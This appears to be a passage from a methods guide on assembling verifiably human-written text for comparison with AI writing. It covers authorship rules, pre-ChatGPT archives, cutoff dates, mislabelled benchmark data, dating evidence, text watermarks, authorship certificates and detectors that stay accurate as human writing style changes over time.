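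Measuring the person's contribution from the prompt doesn't work either. One proposed score compares how hard a text is for a language model to predict with and without the prompt. If the prompt removes 60% of the difficulty, the text counts as 60% human. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, defeated the score by adding eight random codes to a prompt and asking the model to copy them into a news article. The codes are almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so they raise the score a lot. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the prompt given to the scorer included the codes and 15% when it didn't. The prompt may also have come from another model. Neither the prompt nor the text can show whether it did, so a claim about whose ideas are in the text needs a record of how the writer worked.

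### Choosing a rule for each use

The main advantage of a strict rule, under which no language model has written or edited any of the text, is that a researcher can prove a text meets it. An early enough date or a supervised writing session is sufficient proof, and nobody has to argue about how many words a model changed. A strict collection also has more uses later, because a researcher can always have a model edit a clean text but can't recover the original from an edited one.

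The case for a lenient rule is that a strict one excludes the people who rely on AI most, which changes who is in the sample. People who write in a second language may have the most reason to use AI, and would be among the first excluded.

For comparisons of style, the strict rule is better. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found "notably" 27.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 20.6 times as often. If a tenth of the words in a control group came from such edited texts, "notably" would appear at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 27.1 = 3.6 times the true human rate. A chatbot that used the word three times as often as people do would then seem to underuse it. AI ideas matter less here, but the rule has to cover them if the study compares plots or arguments. A lenient rule makes sense only if the question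 is about current practice, such as whether shoppers prefer a chatbot's product descriptions to those that copywriters now deliver. Those copywriters should keep their usual tools, and the study should call the result "professional copy" instead of "human text".

For detectors, the definition should match the policy they will be used to enforce. If a school forbids all AI use, the human set should contain only untouched essays. If it allows corrections, the set must also include corrected essays, or the measured false positive rate will be far too low. For example, if 30% of honest students had a model make the minor corrections that the rules permit, a detector that never flagged an untouched essay would still flag about 16% of honest students, given the 54.6% rate for corrected essays. The safest course is to keep untouched and lightly edited texts in separate sets and report a rate for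 each.

In evaluations, the person's thinking usually matters more than the prose. Someone who reaches a moral judgement alone and has a model tidy the explanation still provides a human answer, but someone who rephrases a chatbot's verdict does not. A rule could therefore allow AI help with wording and forbid it only for ideas, but borrowed ideas are so hard to detect that a complete ban on AI during the task, like the one Kelly and colleagues imposed, is easier to enforce. A complete ban also covers tests in which graders score the writing itself, where a model's edits would raise the human baseline.

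## Taking text from before ChatGPT

The most common way to satisfy a strict rule is to use text from before ChatGPT, as Nakajima and Mizuno did with their journal abstracts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses Reddit posts and comments from January 2021 to November 2022 as its human baseline. Old text is plentiful, but the large archives cover some kinds of writing far better than others, and some of the old text in them was produced by machines.

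### The main archives

A good place to start is the catalogue of pre-AI sources kept by the programmer John Graham-Cumming, who described it in a 2025 blog post, *Low-background Steel: content without AI contamination*. It includes an August 2022 copy of Wikipedia, the free e-book library Project Gutenberg, and a 2020 copy of public code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine. The catalogue only links to these collections, so researchers still have to check each one.

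| Archive | What it offers | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages of nearly every kind, in dated crawls | Spam, menus and machine translation |
| Internet Archive | Dated copies of individual pages | Awkward to download in bulk |
| Wikipedia dumps | Complete copies in hundreds of languages | One genre, with many authors per article |
| Project Gutenberg | Whole books, proofread by volunteers | Mostly about a century old or older |
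| Scholarly abstracts | Precise publication dates and subject labels | One formal, heavily edited genre |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | Over 25,000 US school essays | Only 15 essay tasks |
| BAWE | 2,761 British university texts in 35 disciplines | All from before 2004 |

Common Crawl is the broadest of these, with shop pages, recipes, forums and personal sites. Every page in a crawl is at least as old as the crawl, so a researcher can take a whole crawl from before the cutoff without dating each page. The last safe crawl is from September and October 2022, because the next one, from November and December, includes days after ChatGPT's release. Researchers can also use cleaned versions of Common Crawl, such as C4, a collection of English pages that Google researchers filtered from an April 2019 crawl. Desai and colleagues took 652 of their human documents from C4.

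The Internet Archive is better for checking a page than for building a large sample. A researcher who finds a suitable essay on a live site can look up a copy saved before the cutoff and use its text. Keeping a local copy is also wise. Swan notes that the archive suffered a major cyberattack in 2024 and lost a copyright case over books it had made available during the Covid lockdowns.

Wikipedia's complete downloadable copies, called dumps, are easier to work with. *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022) counted over 6.4 million English articles in April 2022, with more than 4 billion words. That is plenty for a study of encyclopaedic prose, but it can't show how one person writes, because many people edit an article.

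Project Gutenberg consists largely of books whose US copyright has expired, which in 2026 means books from 1930 or earlier. Harvard's library has released a much larger collection of nearly a million public-domain books, which *Massively More Training Text* describes as five times the size of Books3, a set once used to train models. Its provenance is unusually good because each text can be traced to a physical copy on a library shelf. However, the Milwaukee Independent reports that the largest group of books dates from the 19th century. A chatbot's short stories would differ from these books in many ways unrelated to AI.

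The essay collections are less varied than their size suggests. PERSUADE 2.0, with essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, has only 15 tasks and an average of about 1,700 essays per task, so its word frequencies will partly reflect those tasks. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) took only five essays per task from it, 75 in all, for a set of human essays used to test detectors. Another 439 texts came from BAWE, a collection of work by students at Oxford Brookes, Reading and Warwick from more than twenty years ago. The remaining 402 came from the Argument Annotated Essays, a 2017 collection from an online essay forum. Many of those answer questions from IELTS, an English test, so they suit comparisons with people who write in a second language.

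### Thin genres, thin languages and rights

The easiest text to reuse comes mainly from institutions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. According to The Decoder, it includes scientific papers, US patents, court rulings, debates in the British Parliament and old books. About 60% of the collection is code.

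Private and commercial writing is much harder to find. People don't usually publish their emails, job applications or workplace reports, and the best-known public collection of office email comes from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A company may hold suitable text, as the résumé platform in Xu and colleagues' study did, but access depends on the company and on what its users agreed to. Marketing copy is common on the web, but its writers were among the first to have AI tools.

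For languages other than English, *Common Corpus* (2025) offers about two trillion tokens of text that is either out of copyright or under a permissive licence. It includes some languages that rarely appear in training data. However, a large collection of text in a small language may contain little human writing. A program called Lsjbot created most of the articles in the Wikipedia for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, by putting facts from databases into ready-made sentences.

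Another drawback of the Common Pile, *Common Corpus* and the Harvard books is that their makers assembled them to train language models, so they fail Milička's condition that a control text could not have been in the training data. Researchers can't find out which texts most models were trained on. If a model's training data is published, as it is for the two Comma models trained on the Common Pile, they can search it for each control text and drop the matches.

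Licences matter most when a researcher wants to publish the control group. EU law lets research organisations copy works for text mining if they have lawful access to them, while researchers in the United States usually have to rely on fair use. Neither necessarily allows someone to post the full texts online. An open licence would, but EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* explains that a work's licence is hard to determine. The team judged automatic tools too unreliable for everything except code, so they used trusted metadata and manual checks instead. They also removed works they suspected had "laundered" licences, where someone reposts a work under an open licence without the right to do so.

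Privacy can also limit what a researcher keeps. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* never requested usernames, skipped deleted posts, and kept no text or titles after its detector had scored them. This protects the people who posted, but it prevents other researchers from checking the human baseline for faults. Researchers who can't share the texts can share a list of document identifiers, dates and exclusion rules, which lets others rebuild most of the set.

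### Machine text older than ChatGPT

Cebuano Wikipedia is an example of template text, in which software fills names and numbers into sentences that a person wrote once. News agencies have long produced market reports and sports results this way. Such text would count as human under a rule that forbids only language models, even though nobody composed the individual articles. These genres are best left out altogether.

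*Machine-Made Media* (2023) ran a detector on 1,213,983 articles that 3,074 news sites published in January 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and flagged 12,984 of them (1.07%). On average, 0.88% of a mainstream site's articles were flagged, compared with 0.39% of a misinformation site's. One flagged article, a Reuters item that gave little more than the direction of certain markets and funds, looks like template text. The 1.07% is not corrected for false positives, and a false positive rate of 1% would account for nearly all of it.

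The same problem affects estimates for the whole web. Visokay and colleagues found that the raw share of pages flagged as AI-written before late 2022 was well above their low corrected estimate. The correction treats most of those early flags as mistakes, which is probably right. But the researchers measured the false positive rate on pages from before 2022, assuming people wrote them, and the low estimate partly follows from that assumption.

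Language models could write passable text by 2019. *Identifying Machine vs Human-Generated Text in Hausa* (2025) reviews these early models. They include OpenAI's GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and GROVER, which could both write and detect fake news. Both appeared in 2019, and an Arabic version of GPT-2 followed in 2020. In one experiment, people misjudged GPT-2's text more than 30% of the time. These laboratory tests don't measure how much AI text reached the public, and using GPT-2 took some programming skill.

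Anyone with a browser could use machine translation in the 2010s, so it is a more likely contaminant in text from that decade. It is unclear how common it was on the web before 2022, and any cutoff date recent enough to be useful will let some of it through.

### Choosing a cutoff date

An earlier cutoff rules out more kinds of AI writing but leaves older text.

| Text from before | What that rules out | Age of the newest text in December 2026 | Examples of missing topics |
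|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | 4 years | Everyday use of chatbots |
| January 2022 | ChatGPT, with 11 months to spare | Nearly 5 years | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| June 2020 | Public access to GPT-3 as well | 6½ years | Covid vaccination |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 as well | Nearly 8 years | The Covid pandemic |

A cutoff of November 2022 is early enough for most writing by the general public. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. Most of that period came after ChatGPT's release, so the share before the release was probably lower.

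January 2022 is a better default cutoff when the dates are a little uncertain. It excludes only eleven months of pre-ChatGPT text, and a page dated six months too early would still predate ChatGPT. However, text from before this cutoff could still have been written with GPT-3. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. By then, several companies were selling writing tools based on it, mainly for advertisements, product descriptions and blog posts. A control group of marketing copy should therefore end in mid-2020.

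A cutoff before GPT-2 makes sense when even a few AI-written texts would do harm, as in calibrating a detector to a false positive rate of 1% or less. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts meet this cutoff because they end in 2018. Older text is less like current writing, but this is a smaller problem for abstracts than for social media posts, because scientific prose probably changes more slowly.

A researcher who can't decide on a cutoff date can try two and compare the results. Suppose a chatbot uses "crucial" four times as often as people did in 2018 and 3.9 times as often as they did in 2022. Then the choice of cutoff hardly matters, and the newer text is preferable. If the second figure is 2.5, the word is noticeably more common in the newer text, and the comparison alone can't show whether people's writing changed or some of the newer text was written by early AI.

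The cutoff date should apply to when someone else saved the text. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* points out that the date stamp on a document is easy to change. Collections completed before 2022 don't have this problem, and the article describes them as almost certain to be clean.

### From 42,062 records to 34,925 abstracts

Even a collection that predates ChatGPT needs cleaning. Nakajima and Mizuno wanted abstracts from the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), an American journal. They started with OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly publications, and retrieved every record from 2009 to 2018 that was listed under PNAS and had a non-empty abstract field.

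| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve PNAS records with an abstract | – | 42,062 |
| Keep only English articles with a PNAS identifier and no retraction | 4,755 | 37,307 |
| Remove descriptions of the journal | 1,957 | 35,350 |
| Remove summaries for general readers | 422 | 34,928 |
| Remove fragments of fewer than 15 words | 3 | 34,925 |

The first filter used only OpenAlex's labels. A record had to be of the type "article", which excludes items such as editorials and letters if OpenAlex labels them correctly. Its DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, had to begin with the journal's prefix, which guards against papers from elsewhere misfiled under PNAS. The researchers also dropped retracted papers and any record not labelled as English.

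They then checked the text itself and found that in 1,957 of the 37,307 records (5.2%), the abstract field began with a stock sentence describing PNAS as a peer-reviewed journal. If these records had been left in, a detector that flagged the stock sentence would have shown a false positive rate of at least 5.2%, even if it never flagged a real abstract.

Another 422 fields began with "Significance" or "Author Summary". People presumably wrote these too, but for a wider audience, so they are a different genre from the technical abstracts the study was about. The last three records contained the word "a", the phrase "International audience" and part of an erratum notice.

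Typography caused a subtler problem. Publishing and indexing systems had turned curly quotation marks in the human abstracts into straight ones and dashes into pairs of hyphens, while the models' rewrites kept the original symbols. A detector trained on both could have learned to recognise curly quotation marks instead of AI writing. The researchers converted all the texts they used for their own detectors to the plain form, which changed 46.2% of the rewrites and 17.1% of the human abstracts.

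The researchers state that they assumed, based on the date, that people wrote the abstracts. None of these steps tests that assumption. The date is strong evidence against the use of language models, but some authors may have translated part of their abstract with software. OpenAlex's copy also dates from March 2026, long after publication, and the 1,957 stock sentences show that its abstract field does not always match the journal. Comparing a few dozen random records with the published papers would test this with little effort.

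### When a "human" set contains machine text

Desai and colleagues started with 11,689 documents labelled as fully human in 24 public datasets, and excluded 2,002 (17%) before measuring false positives. Some of the excluded documents were snippets of web text from before 2022 to which someone had attached an AI-written summary, so the documents were newer than the original text they contained. Others included the machine-translated spam and non-English documents mentioned earlier.

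These exclusions lowered Claude Opus 5.5's measured error rate. It labelled about 0.7% of all 11,689 documents as AI prose, or roughly 80, but only 0.1% of the 9,687 that remained, or about ten. So about 70 of its flags were on the 2,002 excluded documents, a rate of 3.5%. Some of those flags may have been correct and others may have been errors on human writing in other languages, but the totals don't show how many there were of each.

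*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports a much larger fault in DetectRL, a widely used benchmark that pairs human abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews with AI versions. In one prepared evaluation set and its matching training set, a third of the records labelled human contained machine text (336 of 1,008 and 10,847 of 32,574). The original source files were sound, so the mistake must have happened when someone assembled the prepared sets.

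With labels like these, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 33%. The labels would also distort calibration, as in the earlier example of the 100 AI-written abstracts. A threshold set to flag 1% of the 1,008 records, or about ten, would catch only about 3% of similar AI text.

Shill and Nandi confirmed the fault by comparing the records with the source files. They broke each record into trigrams, which are overlapping runs of three characters ("steel" contains "ste", "tee" and "eel"), and measured how many it shared with the human original and with the machine version. A human-written record shares nearly all its trigrams with the human original. Their sampling program now repeats this check on every run and rejects any sample that fails. The method needs no detector and works for any dataset whose source files are still available.

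Without source files, a search for typical chatbot phrases can reveal a large labelling error. In *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) searched DetectRL's AI texts for openings such as "Here is" and "Sure! Here's", refusals such as "I apologize, upon further reflection", and phrases repeated from the prompt. They found matches in 20,325 of 56,000 entries (36%), though some were ordinary uses of the words. If the 336 mislabelled records were typical of these texts, about 120 would match, far more than expected in human abstracts and reviews. But the match rate ranged from 98.5% for text by an early Claude model to about 2% for ChatGPT's, so finding few matches doesn't prove that a set is free of AI text.

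Sorting helps find simpler faults. Listing the most frequent opening words in a collection will put a stock sentence that occurs 1,957 times at the top, and sorting by length groups fragments together. For web text, comparing each document with a copy saved before the cutoff will reveal a summary that someone added later.

It also pays to read a random sample. If a share *c* of the records is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* records contains none of them is

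chance of missing the fault = (1 − *c*)^*n*

If a third of the records are faulty, as in DetectRL, a sample of ten has less than a 2% chance of including none of them. If 1% are faulty, that chance is 37% for a sample of 100, and it takes about 300 records to bring it down to 5%. These figures assume that the reader recognises a faulty record on sight, which is reasonable for boilerplate and spam but not for fluent machine prose or a good translation. No reliable test for machine translation exists, so the practical choice is to use text from writers known to have worked in their own language, or to leave out doubtful languages, as Desai and colleagues did.

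Researchers can use a detector to find records worth reading, but they shouldn't use it to choose which ones to remove if they will later measure its false positive rate on the same set. Reading only the flagged documents and discarding those that look odd will lower the measured rate even if the detector hasn't improved. To avoid this, researchers should write down the exclusion rules before running the detector, apply them to flagged and unflagged documents alike, and report the rate before and after the exclusions.

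## Establishing when a text was written

A cutoff date keeps AI-generated text out of a control group only if the texts are dated correctly, and one text can have several dates that prove different things.

### Four kinds of date

| Date | What it establishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed on the page | When the publisher claims the text appeared | The publisher can enter any date |
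| Last edit | When the publisher's system last recorded a change | Many pages omit it, and it doesn't show what changed |
| Capture by an archive | The captured text existed by then | The live page may have changed since |
| Release of a dataset | Every text in that release existed by then | Later versions may contain new or altered text |

The first two dates come from the publisher and can differ on the same page. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026), an article on the journalism site Nieman Lab, shows a time of 2:27 p.m. on 24 November. The page's code also records a change at 2:35 p.m., but readers don't see that time. The change could have been as small as a corrected comma or as large as a replaced paragraph.

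A capture or a dataset release usually involves someone other than the publisher, so it is better evidence. Either one sets the latest date the text could have been written. The text may be much older, but that doesn't matter if the only question is whether it predates ChatGPT. For a dataset, the researcher needs the files from the original release. Nakajima and Mizuno's OpenAlex copy, for example, is from 2026, so its date alone wouldn't show that the wording is old.

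### A page dated 2019

Suppose a gardening site has an article dated May 2019, and the Wayback Machine first captured it in March 2024. The capture proves only that the article existed by March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The owner may have written it in 2019, or had a chatbot write it in 2023 and backdated it to make the site look established. A late first capture isn't evidence of backdating, since archives often take years to find a small site. But nothing outside the page supports the 2019 date, so the article can't go into a control group that requires proof of when each text was written.

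If a web archive first captured the page in June 2021, the printed date hardly matters, because the text existed at least 17 months before ChatGPT's release. The text would meet a cutoff of January 2022 but not the stricter cutoff of June 2020, because only the site's owner vouches for any date before the capture.

The researcher also has to use the text of the 2021 capture. If the article had 600 words then and has 900 now, the other 300 could have come from a chatbot. The Wayback Machine's index helps to find such changes because it lists a short code for each capture, computed from the page's content. Captures with the same code have the same content, but if the codes differ, the change could be just an advertisement.

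Requiring an early capture will skew the sample toward English pages, institutional pages and pages that many others link to, because archives tend to capture these sooner.

### Hashes and timestamps

The codes in the index are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same code. With a common function called SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Combined with a timestamp from an independent service, a hash can prove that a text existed by a certain date:

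1. Someone saves the text as a file and computes its hash.
2. They send the hash to a timestamping service, which never sees the text itself.
3. The service adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together with a secret key. Some services also record the hash in a public ledger, such as Bitcoin's, of which many computers hold copies.
4. Years later, anyone with the file can compute the hash again, compare it with the stamped one and check the signature.

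If everything matches, the file existed at the stamped time. To fake this with a newer text, a forger would need one with the same hash as the old file. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible hashes, or about 10^77, so at a billion trillion guesses a second the search would take around 10^48 years. A dishonest service or a stolen key is a more realistic danger, so the service should have no stake in the result, and two services are better than one. Signing methods also weaken with age, so to keep its proofs valid, an archive has to stamp them again with a newer method while the old one is still secure.

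The proof covers only the exact file. Even straightening a curly quotation mark, as Nakajima and Mizuno did, changes the hash, so researchers who clean their texts should keep the originals too.

A timestamp doesn't show who wrote a text, because a student can stamp a chatbot's essay seconds after generating it. It also doesn't show how long the text existed before it was stamped. If someone stamps a scan of a 2019 diary in December 2026, the stamp proves only that the scan existed by then, when a chatbot could have written the text. For new text, the main use of a timestamp is to record which texts are in a control group. If researchers stamp the collection before they run a detector on it, they can show later that they didn't remove texts because of the results.

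### Counting independent witnesses

A public dataset from August 2026 contains 5,034 titles and abstracts from arXiv, a server where scientists post their papers, and gives a date by which each text existed. It also counts the independent organisations that recorded each text. Twenty captures by one archive count only once, because a single mistake or break-in could affect all twenty.

Every record in the dataset has only one witness, arXiv itself. Even so, 2,500 records (49.7%) qualify as "low-background", which requires proof that the text existed before 2021 and a high enough probability that a human wrote it. For a typical abstract from 2019, the estimated probability is 99.4%, with a 90% interval that starts at about 85%. The lower end of the interval must be at least 80%. If the threshold were 90%, no record would qualify, because the method treats a single witness as weak support,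 however reliable it is.

The dates are more useful than the probabilities. A program collected the records from arXiv's public data without analysing the prose, so better language models can't make the dates less reliable. The probabilities depend on an assumed share of machine text, about 0.5% for 2019, and the maker chose not to adjust them against texts of known origin.

Even the dates need checking. The dataset describes them as dates of first submission, but some don't match the papers' arXiv identifiers, which contain the year and month of submission. One mathematics paper's identifier is from June 2017, while its date in the dataset is 28 February 2019, probably that of a later revision. This error does no harm with a 2021 cutoff. But if the dataset paired a revised abstract with its original date, an abstract submitted in 2019 and rewritten with a chatbot in 2024 would pass. Few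 people are likely to have looked for such errors, because the dataset comes from a single account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, and shows 18 downloads in a month.

For web pages, a second record of the date is often easy to find. If both the Internet Archive and Common Crawl captured the same text before the cutoff, an error in one of them wouldn't undermine the date.

### Gaps in the archives

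Researchers can't use an archive to date a page it never saved. A 2024 Pew study cited by the Internet Archive found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Internet Archive's analysis found that its Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. Captures can also disappear, since site owners can ask the archive to exclude their pages.

News publishers have recently begun to restrict web archives' access to their sites, mostly because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 news sites in May 2026 that disallowed at least one bot associated with the Internet Archive, up from 241 in January. Of these sites, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. No publisher had confirmed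 to them that an AI company had taken its articles this way.

The real rise is probably smaller than the difference between the two totals, because by May the reporters had checked more sites and added more bots to their list. They also counted a bot that the Wayback Machine doesn't use, according to its director, Mark Graham, because publishers were blocking it in the belief that the archive did use it. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) has the same problem. It counted 23 major news sites blocking "ia_archiverbot", which Graham told Deck and Tameez the Wayback Machine doesn't use either. Some of these sites may have tried to block the archive and failed.

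Most of the sites in these counts rely on robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each bot may visit. Bots can ignore it. The New York Times has confirmed that it is also "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers, so they can't fetch its pages, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Guardian still lets the crawler in, but WIRED reports that the newspaper has its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. A capture from 2019 may therefore exist but be unavailable to researchers.

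Some publishers now block every bot they haven't approved. Deck reports that Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, adopted this policy in May 2026, with more than 60 approved bots. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers do the same. The policy also blocks archives' bots unless the publisher approves them.

For old text, it makes sense to download the captures soon and store them with their addresses and hashes. Bulk downloads may be slow, because the Wayback Machine limits them to deter AI companies. Text published from now on is harder to protect. If no archive can save a newspaper's article in 2026, a researcher in 2030 will have to rely on the newspaper for the article's original date and wording.

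### Marks on AI text

The date of a text written today can't show that a person wrote it, so the evidence has to concern how the text was produced. One kind of evidence is a content credential, a signed note in a file's metadata that records where the file came from. Camera makers and AI companies both use the main standard, C2PA. But plain text has no metadata, so the credential is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of the file. For text, AI companies use watermarks instead.

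Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

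A simplified example shows why length and editing matter. In a 400-word essay with 200 places where the key favours one of two equally good words, a person who doesn't know the key will pick the favoured word about 100 times, give or take 7. The model will pick it all 200 times. If someone then rewrites half of the model's essay, it will still have about 150 matches, far more than expected by chance. But if a person wrote the essay and the model changed only eight of those words, the expected number of matches is 104 (8 from the model and 96 by chance), which is too close to 100 to distinguish the essay from an unaided one.

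European Union law now requires marks of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make AI output machine-detectable, though systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the code calls for watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Independent researchers are also supposed to get free access to the detection tools, though Anthropic's is still in a private preview that researchers must apply to join.

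China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the text, but it must then keep a log for at least six months.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Most AI text now online is older than these duties, and much of the new text falls outside them. The AI Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which includes spelling and grammar correction under European Commission guidelines. Researchers who want a control group with no language-model editing therefore can't rely on the law to mark the texts they need to exclude. The duty to tell readers about AI text is even narrower, covering only text published to inform the public on matters of public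 interest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, this duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper therefore doesn't have to visibly label a column that a chatbot drafted and an editor checked.

Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can also remove a watermark, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some of Anthropic's older models don't reliably leave a watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is. Each company has its own key, so a check for Claude's watermark can't find text from another company's model. OpenAI's watermarking covered mainly images and audio as of August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). People who run an open model on their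 own computer can usually switch the watermark off.

Even a fairly good set of watermark checks would miss many AI texts. In a random sample of 1,000 recent English pages, about 330 would contain AI text, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. If the checks found half of these and flagged no human-written pages, 835 pages would remain, of which 165 (20%) would still contain AI text. The real share would be higher now, because most of those pages were written before watermarks were common.

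A detected watermark is more informative, but it can't show how much of the text the model wrote. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A researcher who excludes all AI-written and AI-edited text can drop every marked text, but one who allows some AI editing can't decide from the watermark alone whether to keep a text.

### Certificates of human authorship

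Some organisations certify text as human-written. The best-known scheme is the "Human Authored" mark for books, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced in January 2025. Authors register a book, sign an agreement that a person wrote the text, and may then print the mark on the cover. The scheme allows minor AI help, such as spelling and grammar checks, so a certified book could still fail a strict rule against AI use.

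The certificate depends on the author's word. The agreement gives authors a reason to be honest, since those who make a false claim could lose the right to use the mark and damage their reputation. But nobody watched them write, and an author who expects the mark to sell more copies also has a reason to lie. A digital signature wouldn't change this, because it can prove who made the claim and when, but not that the claim is true.

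Certified books may still be useful where a few false claims would do little damage, such as in comparing chapter lengths, but they are much too risky for calibrating a detector. A certificate is more convincing if the author can also produce dated drafts or, better, a record of the writing as it happened.

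## Allowing for the age of archived text

A reliable date before ChatGPT's release is good evidence that people wrote a text, but it also means the text is old. If a researcher compares human product descriptions from 2021 with AI ones from 2026, the two sets differ in age as well as authorship. The newer set will cover newer products, follow newer fashions in advertising and use words that were rare five years earlier. The comparison alone can't show whether a difference between the sets comes from AI, the passage of time or both.

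Drift is change over time in how people write, whether or not AI causes it. It can be large for single words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) compared scientific abstracts from 2020 and 2024 and found that "mash" had become ten times as common, though ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. The study attributed a word's rise to AI only if the rise had no other obvious explanation and ChatGPT used the word in abstracts significantly more than people did.

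### A simulation in which AI arrived in 2010

Measuring how drift affects a detector is hard because the test requires recent text that is certainly human. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) avoided this problem by using older abstracts. They pretended that AI writing had spread after 2010, so that a developer could trust only human text from 2010 or earlier. People actually wrote practically all abstracts up to 2020, so the researchers could still count the detector's mistakes.

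They sampled 10,000 arXiv abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020. To make AI versions, they had four language models summarise abstracts, write new ones from the summaries and check the grammar. They trained a small detector on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 AI ones, then tested it on other abstracts from each year. The detector judged one sentence at a time, which is much harder than judging a whole document.

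The detector classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 14.1% to 26.6%, although the detector had not changed. Its scores for AI text stayed fairly stable over the same years.

Ren and colleagues also tested Liang and colleagues' widely used method for estimating the AI share of a collection from its word frequencies. On human-written sentences, it estimated an AI share of 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, though the true share was about zero in both years.

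That is an increase of 12.8 percentage points in ten years. If drift continued at that rate, using human examples from 2021 would make the method overestimate the AI share of 2026 text by about six points. This is a rough guide, because other kinds of writing may change faster or slower than abstracts. The mix of subjects on arXiv also shifted towards computer science during the decade, so part of the increase may come from a change in who was writing. Comparing abstracts within one subject would exclude that part.

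Drift also seems to affect estimates of current AI use. The researchers trained detectors on 2020 text and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The increase in AI use estimated by ordinary detectors was more than three times as large as the increase estimated by a detector designed to handle drift. Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one, which suggests that a large commercial detector can still handle the drift since 2020, at least in scientific abstracts.

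### Learning from unlabelled current text

The drift-resistant detector doesn't need human examples. It learns from text that is known to be AI-written, which is easy to produce, and from a current mixture of human and AI text without labels. Training works roughly like this:

1. The researcher has language models write a set of texts and labels them AI.
2. The researcher collects current texts whose authorship is unknown.
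3. The program estimates what share of the mixture is AI-written and sets aside that share of the texts, choosing those that look most like the known AI texts.
4. It treats the remaining texts as human, retrains the detector and returns to step 3.

For example, if the program estimates that 30% of 1,000 texts are AI-written, it sets aside the 300 most AI-like and learns current human style from the other 700. Some of the 700 will be AI texts, but the estimate and the sorting should improve with each round.

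The reasoning is that a good detector should flag all the known AI texts and as little of the mixture as possible. The AI texts in the mixture resemble the known ones, so the detector has to keep flagging them and can only reduce its flags by no longer flagging human texts. Ren and colleagues prove that this works perfectly under ideal conditions, where some detector can separate human from AI text without error and the known AI texts are typical of those in the mixture.

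In the simulation, this detector recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020. When it was also trained on labelled human text from 2010, its recognition rate fell from 91.1% for 2010 sentences to 85.9% for 2020 sentences, so adding old human examples made it somewhat more sensitive to drift.

However, the detector without human examples was worse than ordinary detectors at recognising AI text. That may partly explain its lower estimate of recent AI use, although Pangram's similar figure suggests that the estimate wasn't far off. This weakness is serious for someone assembling a control group, because missed AI texts end up in the sample. An ordinary detector trained on old text, by contrast, wrongly rejects the human texts that differ most from the old style, so the remaining texts will look older than human writing really is.

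The simulation was also easier than real use. Half of the mixture was AI-written, and the known AI texts came from the same four models that wrote that half. A researcher in 2026 doesn't know which models the writers used or how they prompted them. Ren and colleagues did not test the method when human writing and AI models change at the same time, and they doubt that it will still work after many years of such changes.

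### Matching topic and period

Researchers who compare AI and human writing directly have a simpler defence, which is to have the AI write about the same things as the archived texts. If the human texts are product descriptions from 2021, the researcher can give a model the facts about each product and ask for a description of the same length. Neither set will then mention products from 2026. Xu and colleagues matched their texts this way by having models rewrite résumés, and Reinhart and colleagues did so by having models continue published papers.

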